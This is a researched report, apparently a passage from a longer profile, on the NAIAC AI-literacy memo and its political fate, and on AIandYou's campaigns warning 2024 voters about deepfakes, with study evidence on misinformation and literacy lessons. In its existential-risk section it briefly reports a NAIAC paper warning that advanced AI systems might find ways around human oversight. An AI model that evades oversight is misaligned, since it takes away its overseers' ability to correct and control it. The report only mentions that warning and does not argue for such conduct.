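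### Whether the committee recommended it

The memo's title begins with "Recommendations", but the disclaimer on page 11, which distances the full committee from the memo's opinions, also states that it "does not offer formal recommendations". NAIAC's own records contradict this. The committee's website, preserved as NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists the memo among its recommendations, separately from its "non-decisional" documents. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list, does the same, and the year-two report includes the memo among documents that the committee "deliberated on and published".

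The disclaimer may be left over from an earlier draft. Another NAIAC proposal from the same month, *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023), has no such disclaimer. The committee seems to have treated the campaign as its recommendation. It is harder to claim that all the members endorsed every sentence, including the definition of AI literacy, because the document includes a disclaimer to the contrary.

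The second proposal is closer in one respect to what Gonzales had asked of employers at Brookings. It concerns older workers, veterans, military spouses and caregivers, and would seek "measurable commitments from employers" on hiring, mentoring, training and working conditions. People could check whether employers had met these commitments, which they can't do with the voluntary ones in the literacy memo. Nothing connects Gonzales with drafting this proposal.

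### Existential risk

In October 2023 the committee issued a short statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) says that arguments about this risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. It takes no position on how likely such a catastrophe is. Policymakers have limited attention, and the committee assumes that talk of the distant danger may displace work on present harms. Efforts to address the two need not compete, since a rule requiring developers to test their systems could help with both.

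The committee also considered future dangers. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), from the same month, warned that more sophisticated systems might find ways around human oversight. Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) pointed out that Congress wanted the committee's advice on subjects including progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks.

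Gonzales said nothing about existential risk on the Brookings panel. Her closest remark was that people still think of AI as *The Matrix* or *Star Wars*, but she was commenting on how little people know about the AI they use, and the remark doesn't show what she thinks of the danger. The committee's statement fits her focus on everyday harms, but that is not enough to attribute it to her.

### What happened to the campaign

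Biden signed his executive order on October 30, 2023, just before the memo came out. NAIAC's summary of its own influence lists eight of its ideas that the order put into practice, such as appointing a chief AI officer in each agency, but the literacy campaign is not among them. The education group planned to match its proposals to sections of the order, hoping to find a place for them there.

Congress came closer to acting in December 2023, when Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, and Larry Bucshon, a Republican from Indiana, introduced a bill. *H. R. 6791 (AI Literacy Act of 2023)* (AGORA, 2023) would have added AI literacy to the skills covered by the Digital Equity Act of 2021 and let schools, colleges, libraries and similar institutions use that act's competitive grants to teach it. The bill never became law.

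Gonzales may have influenced the bill, but these documents contain no statement that the memo or her answer led to it. The aide who questioned her at Brookings worked for the bill's sponsor, and the bill followed the memo by a few weeks and built on the same digital equity program. But her answer concerned what employers owe their staff, while the bill places no duties on employers and deals mostly with schools and colleges, which she thought already had the most attention.

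The committee tried again with a new administration. It was discussing a transition report by October 2024, before the election, and in January 2025 it had a draft ready, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*. The draft proposes a national literacy campaign, a White House summit, basic AI classes and public information. The committee also tried to flatter Trump by crediting him with signing the law that created it, although he had vetoed that law.

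The argument for AI literacy changed with the change of President. The 2023 memo had stressed informed choices and the risk of an AI divide. The draft begins by calling low literacy and fear "significant barriers to its wide-scale adoption", although it still singles out women and underrepresented communities as people whom AI could leave behind. It also describes AI literacy as including adoption. By that description, a person who understands an AI product and sensibly declines to use it is less literate than one who uses it. This fits poorly with Gonzales's aim of letting people decide for themselves, and with the research by Tully and colleagues, in which people who knew more about AI were often less keen on it. The draft's plan for the campaign does not mention the AI Literacy Fund.

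Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, promoted AI literacy mainly for young people. It set up a White House task force and a national AI challenge for students, and encouraged teacher training and partnerships with companies to produce material for schools. Workers appear chiefly in a section on apprenticeships, so Gonzales's complaint about the missing middle applies to this order almost as well as it did to the programs she described in 2023.

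Two weeks later the administration cancelled the digital equity grants, which Trump had called racist and unconstitutional. The memo had used the digital equity program as its framework, the House bill would have amended the law behind that program, and the January draft had suggested expanding federal money for digital literacy. All three had relied on existing funding to avoid the harder task of finding new money, which left them vulnerable when that funding ended.

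Federal work on AI literacy for adults continued in February 2026, when the Labor Department published a framework for teaching workers how AI works, how to direct it and how to evaluate its output. The framework offers guidance to people who run training programs, but it does not require employers to explain how they use AI on their own staff.

Gonzales's term ended in April 2025, as did the terms of the other remaining original members. According to NAIAC, only four members of the main committee, all appointed in September 2024, had terms running to September 2027. NIST's list of the committee's publications consists of copies archived on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump took office, and the newest is from October 2024. It is unclear whether the committee still meets.

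## AIandYou's campaigns on deepfakes and the 2024 election

On October 3, 2023, a month before the literacy memo proposed a national campaign, Gonzales launched a small one through AIandYou. The organization followed it in March 2024 with "Behind the Headlines", which was planned to run until the presidential election that November. Both campaigns warned voters about misinformation made with AI, especially deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that someone appears to say or do something they did not.

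Gonzales had given her reasons that August in Marketplace's *The dangers of AI in the 2024 elections* (2023). She said that anyone with a laptop could now make a deepfake, that campaigns could use AI to tailor true or false messages to individual voters, and that regulators would not act in time. The election would therefore "come down to AI literacy". When the host asked what the platforms should do, she replied that companies respond well to rules, and that without rules voters would have to do the checking.

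Fernandez (2023) covered the first launch in the Politico article *Nonprofit group plans ad campaign using AI misinfo to fight AI misinfo*. Gonzales told her that democracy was at risk if people did not understand the basics of AI, and that people talked about digital literacy but "nobody is embracing the idea of AI literacy". Gonzales thought the debate about AI had focused on policy and neglected voters who see a fake video on social media or a fake image on a flier.

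### What AIandYou planned and what it did

According to Keenan (2023), in *Latina-Led Nonprofit Launches AI & The 2024 Election Public Awareness Campaign*, the website offered an explainer video, a database of election-related AI news, answers to common questions and a glossary at the October launch. The main audience was women and young people of color, and AIandYou (2023) promised material in English and Spanish. AIandYou was still planning much of the rest of the campaign, including a town hall the next month, ads in Spanish and help from small social media accounts with loyal followers.

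Gonzales hoped to raise $3 million for the campaign, but AIandYou's donations for all its work in 2023 and 2024 came to about $1.14 million, so the campaign must have been much smaller than she intended. The philanthropy of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had an obvious interest in the subject. It had given AIandYou $125,000 since 2020, according to MediaPost's *Zuckerberg-Backed Nonprofit Launches Voter Campaign On AI Misinformation*. Nothing suggests that the money shaped the message, though asking voters to check what they see places less of a burden on Facebook than asking the company to do it.

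The most unusual plan was to teach people about deepfakes by showing them one. José Villa, president of the campaign's advertising agency, Sensis, told Fernandez that during the primaries a voter might come across an AI-generated video of, for example, President Biden saying something he never said. A message at the end would disclose that the video was fake and direct the viewer to AIandYou's resources. The agency was still developing the ads. Viewers could miss the disclosure by scrolling away before the end, and anyone could remove it and repost the rest of the video.

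There is no sign that the Biden ad ever ran, and the version that AIandYou carried out was gentler. At a 2024 online conference transcribed by Girl Geek X (2024), Gonzales played the campaign's video, about four and a half minutes long, and then told the audience that the narrator's voice was not hers but one she had made with an AI tool in about five minutes. This follows Villa's steps without impersonating a politician, and it shows convincingly how easy it has become to fake a voice. But viewers don't get to practice on anything resembling a political deception.

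AIandYou (2024) announced Behind the Headlines with bigger partners: LeanIn.Org, where Gonzales is on the board; the voter organization Voto Latino; and the Spanish-language broadcaster TelevisaUnivision. TelevisaUnivision and the Latino Community Foundation also supported the campaign financially. It addressed women and Black and Hispanic communities, and the plan combined short explainer videos in English and Spanish with social media, webinars, events and advertisements. Gonzales also gave an hour-long webinar in February, *What is AI?* (League of Women Voters, 2024).

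Neither launch announcement includes a target for how many people the campaign would reach, and AIandYou does not seem to have published a count afterwards. The organizer of The Future US, another group making ads against deepfakes that year, hoped influencers would carry its message to 75 million people, according to Axios' *New effort to "inoculate" U.S. voters against AI misinformation* (2024). TelevisaUnivision could have given AIandYou a very large audience, depending on how often it showed the material.

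### How much AI misinformation there was

AIandYou predicted that AI would make misinformation in 2024 "unprecedented". Some increase in AI fakes was nearly certain, since this was the first presidential election in which ordinary people could make convincing ones. In August 2023, Gonzales also correctly told Marketplace to expect a phone call that sounded like a candidate but was AI. Five months later, robocalls imitating Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The calls reached up to 25,000 voters, according to the Munich Security Conference.

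But researchers found fewer deepfakes than the warnings implied. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfakes posted on social media between May and December 2024, 169 of them still images. Nearly two-thirds date from six days in mid-August, around the Democratic convention and just after Elon Musk's company xAI released an image generator with few restrictions. The timing looks more like people trying out a new tool than a sustained operation against voters.

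Most deception did not need AI. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. They estimated that similar versions of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars each at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary techniques such as slowing down a recording, appeared seven times as often as AI content in the American election.

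These counts are incomplete because Postiglione and colleagues excluded 59 items that were no longer online, and because researchers can't see most of what people forward privately on WhatsApp, which many Latinos use. The best check on that gap is from Laura Zommer, co-founder of a fact-checking service for Spanish speakers in the United States. A week before the vote, she wrote in *Electoral Disinformation, But No AI Revolution Ahead of the US Election* (2024) that AI had increased the amount of false content but had not greatly changed the methods of the people spreading it.

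The warnings may have helped. A researcher who tracks political deepfakes told PolitiFact that attention from advocates, officials and the public "did matter". But technology companies also restricted their tools and labeled some AI content, and nobody can tell how much each of these contributed. The effect of a single small nonprofit like AIandYou is even harder to isolate.

The campaign's video also overstated the lack of regulation. Its narrator says there are "no rules, regulations, or consequences" for creating false information during the election campaign. But rules against deceptive robocalls had existed for years, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind the Biden call $6 million. Gonzales was more accurate about how little some of the newer laws achieved. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* describes a political campaign that aired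 an altered ad without the disclaimer its state required, then added the disclaimer and kept running the ad without penalty. It found no clear evidence that unlabeled deepfakes were rarer in states that restricted them.

Her warnings fit the 2026 midterms better, because by then campaigns were making the kind of ad Villa had imagined. In November 2025, *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) described a video from Mike Collins's Senate campaign in Georgia in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say, though he never did, that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivering remarks Talarico had really made, but with some wording changed and some context missing, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). These reports predate the vote and can't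 show whether the ads changed anyone's mind. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) points out that such ads may even backfire on the campaigns that run them.

An earlier deepfake of Talarico, from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, had an "AI GENERATED" label, but critics said the label was easy to miss, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*. A voter who notices the label knows the video is a deepfake, which is what AIandYou wanted to teach, but she still doesn't know which words are Talarico's or what he meant by them.

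The campaign's message about personalized persuasion has also gained support since 2024. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports on studies in which chatbots changed voters' preferences more than traditional video ads did. In a Wisconsin court race, a company used AI to answer voters' questions by text. It messaged more than a million people and had over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or only about one for every hundred people messaged. The report doesn't suggest that the chatbot deceived anyone, and knowing how to spot a deepfake would not have helped voters judge its answers.

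### Which voters were most at risk

AIandYou said it focused on women and young people of color because they had swung recent elections, which made them "ideal targets". Two months earlier, Gonzales had named undecided and new voters as the targets, reasoning that committed partisans rarely switch sides. These groups overlap but are not the same. On the eve of the election, she applied the first argument to Latinos, calling them "prime for misinformation" in Axios' *How Latinos can avoid election misinformation* (2024). She imagined a fake post about a polling station fire that would keep people at home, and false claims about the count after the polls closed.

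This explains why somebody might want to deceive these voters, but it isn't evidence that anybody targeted them more than other voters. The deepfake studies can't settle the question because they record who appears in a fake, not who saw it. Donald Trump appears in 48 percent of the items that Postiglione and colleagues collected, and Kamala Harris in 34 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt the underlying theory. They argue that misinformation works mainly on people who already agree with it, and those are the committed partisans Gonzales considered poor targets.

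The evidence that Spanish speakers faced a particular problem is better for chatbots than for deepfakes. Just before the election, Salomon and Burke (2024) reported for the Associated Press that AI models produced election falsehoods more often in Spanish than in English. AIandYou's video doesn't warn about this. It presents chatbots that answer voters' questions as a benefit of AI, then tells people to do their own research. A voter who followed that advice by asking a chatbot in Spanish could have ended up worse informed.

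Choosing an audience by ethnicity can also cause offense. In Axios' *First AI election renews battle against Spanish-language misinformation* (2024), a Trump adviser called the Democrats' campaign against disinformation "disgusting and condescending" because it implied that "we" could not tell fact from fiction. The remark was partisan and was not about AIandYou, which describes its campaign as nonpartisan. Gonzales's own experience is a good reply to it. She told the Girl Geek X audience that she had almost clicked on a fake Taylor Swift advertisement for cookware, although she worked with AI every day. She stopped because she wondered why Swift would be selling it.

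### Whether the teaching protects people

The literacy memo cites an encouraging 2020 trial by the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues. They showed people Facebook's short tips for spotting false news, then asked them and a group that had not seen the tips to rate the accuracy of headlines. The tips widened the gap between people's ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 percent in a representative American sample and by 17.5 percent among highly educated Indians online. The share of Americans who judged false headlines accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent. The effect was still measurable in the United States several weeks later, but not in India. In a mostly rural part of northern India, where few people used social media, the tips had no effect.

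Warnings about deepfakes can backfire. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested them in two online survey experiments with political videos, published in 2022. The warnings did not help people identify the fakes, and they made people more likely to think that any video they watched was fake, including genuine ones. A politician can exploit that doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated.

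AIandYou's video comes close to being this kind of warning, because its main instruction is to believe nothing in the election without researching it first. Nobody has time to research everything, so many people will either ignore the advice or stop believing things. The think tank ISD quotes a voter in 2024 who had stopped believing things: "I frankly am not sure where you can seek reality anymore." Gonzales's advice in Axios to stick to trusted sources is more practical, although the video also says that no single source will be reliable.

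More specific teaching can avoid the problem. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none. The lessons were:

- written hints about common errors, such as extra fingers or impossible shadows
- the same hints with example pictures
- a game in which people clicked on the errors
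- practice at telling real images from fakes, with immediate feedback
- an explanation of how image generators work

Everyone then judged ten fake images and five real ones, and the researchers invited them back two weeks later to judge a new set. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize fakes by up to 13 percentage points. Unlike earlier lessons on deepfake images, they did not reduce trust in real images.

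The result is promising, but the test used only still images, and participants knew that some were fake, unlike people scrolling through their phones. Hints about fingers also become less useful as image generators improve. Gonzales's question about why Swift would be selling cookware should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the picture.

The feedback lesson is the closest of the five to Villa's plan, because people see a fake and then learn that it was fake. But the lesson used as many real images as fake ones, so people also practiced recognizing real ones. An ad campaign that shows only deepfakes doesn't give them that practice. AIandYou could have added real clips of politicians to its videos at little expense.

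AIandYou does not appear to have evaluated either campaign. Neither its January 2025 release about the seniors' program nor its *Susan Gonzales Selected as Women in AI North America Finalist* (2025), about an award for social impact, mentions the election work. AIandYou could have afforded a basic test in which half of 1,200 participants watched the video, in English or Spanish, before everyone judged the same mixture of real and fake clips. At the $12 an hour that Geissler and colleagues paid their participants, half an hour of each person's time would have cost $7,200 in total, about a ninth of what AIandYou spent on advertising in 2024.
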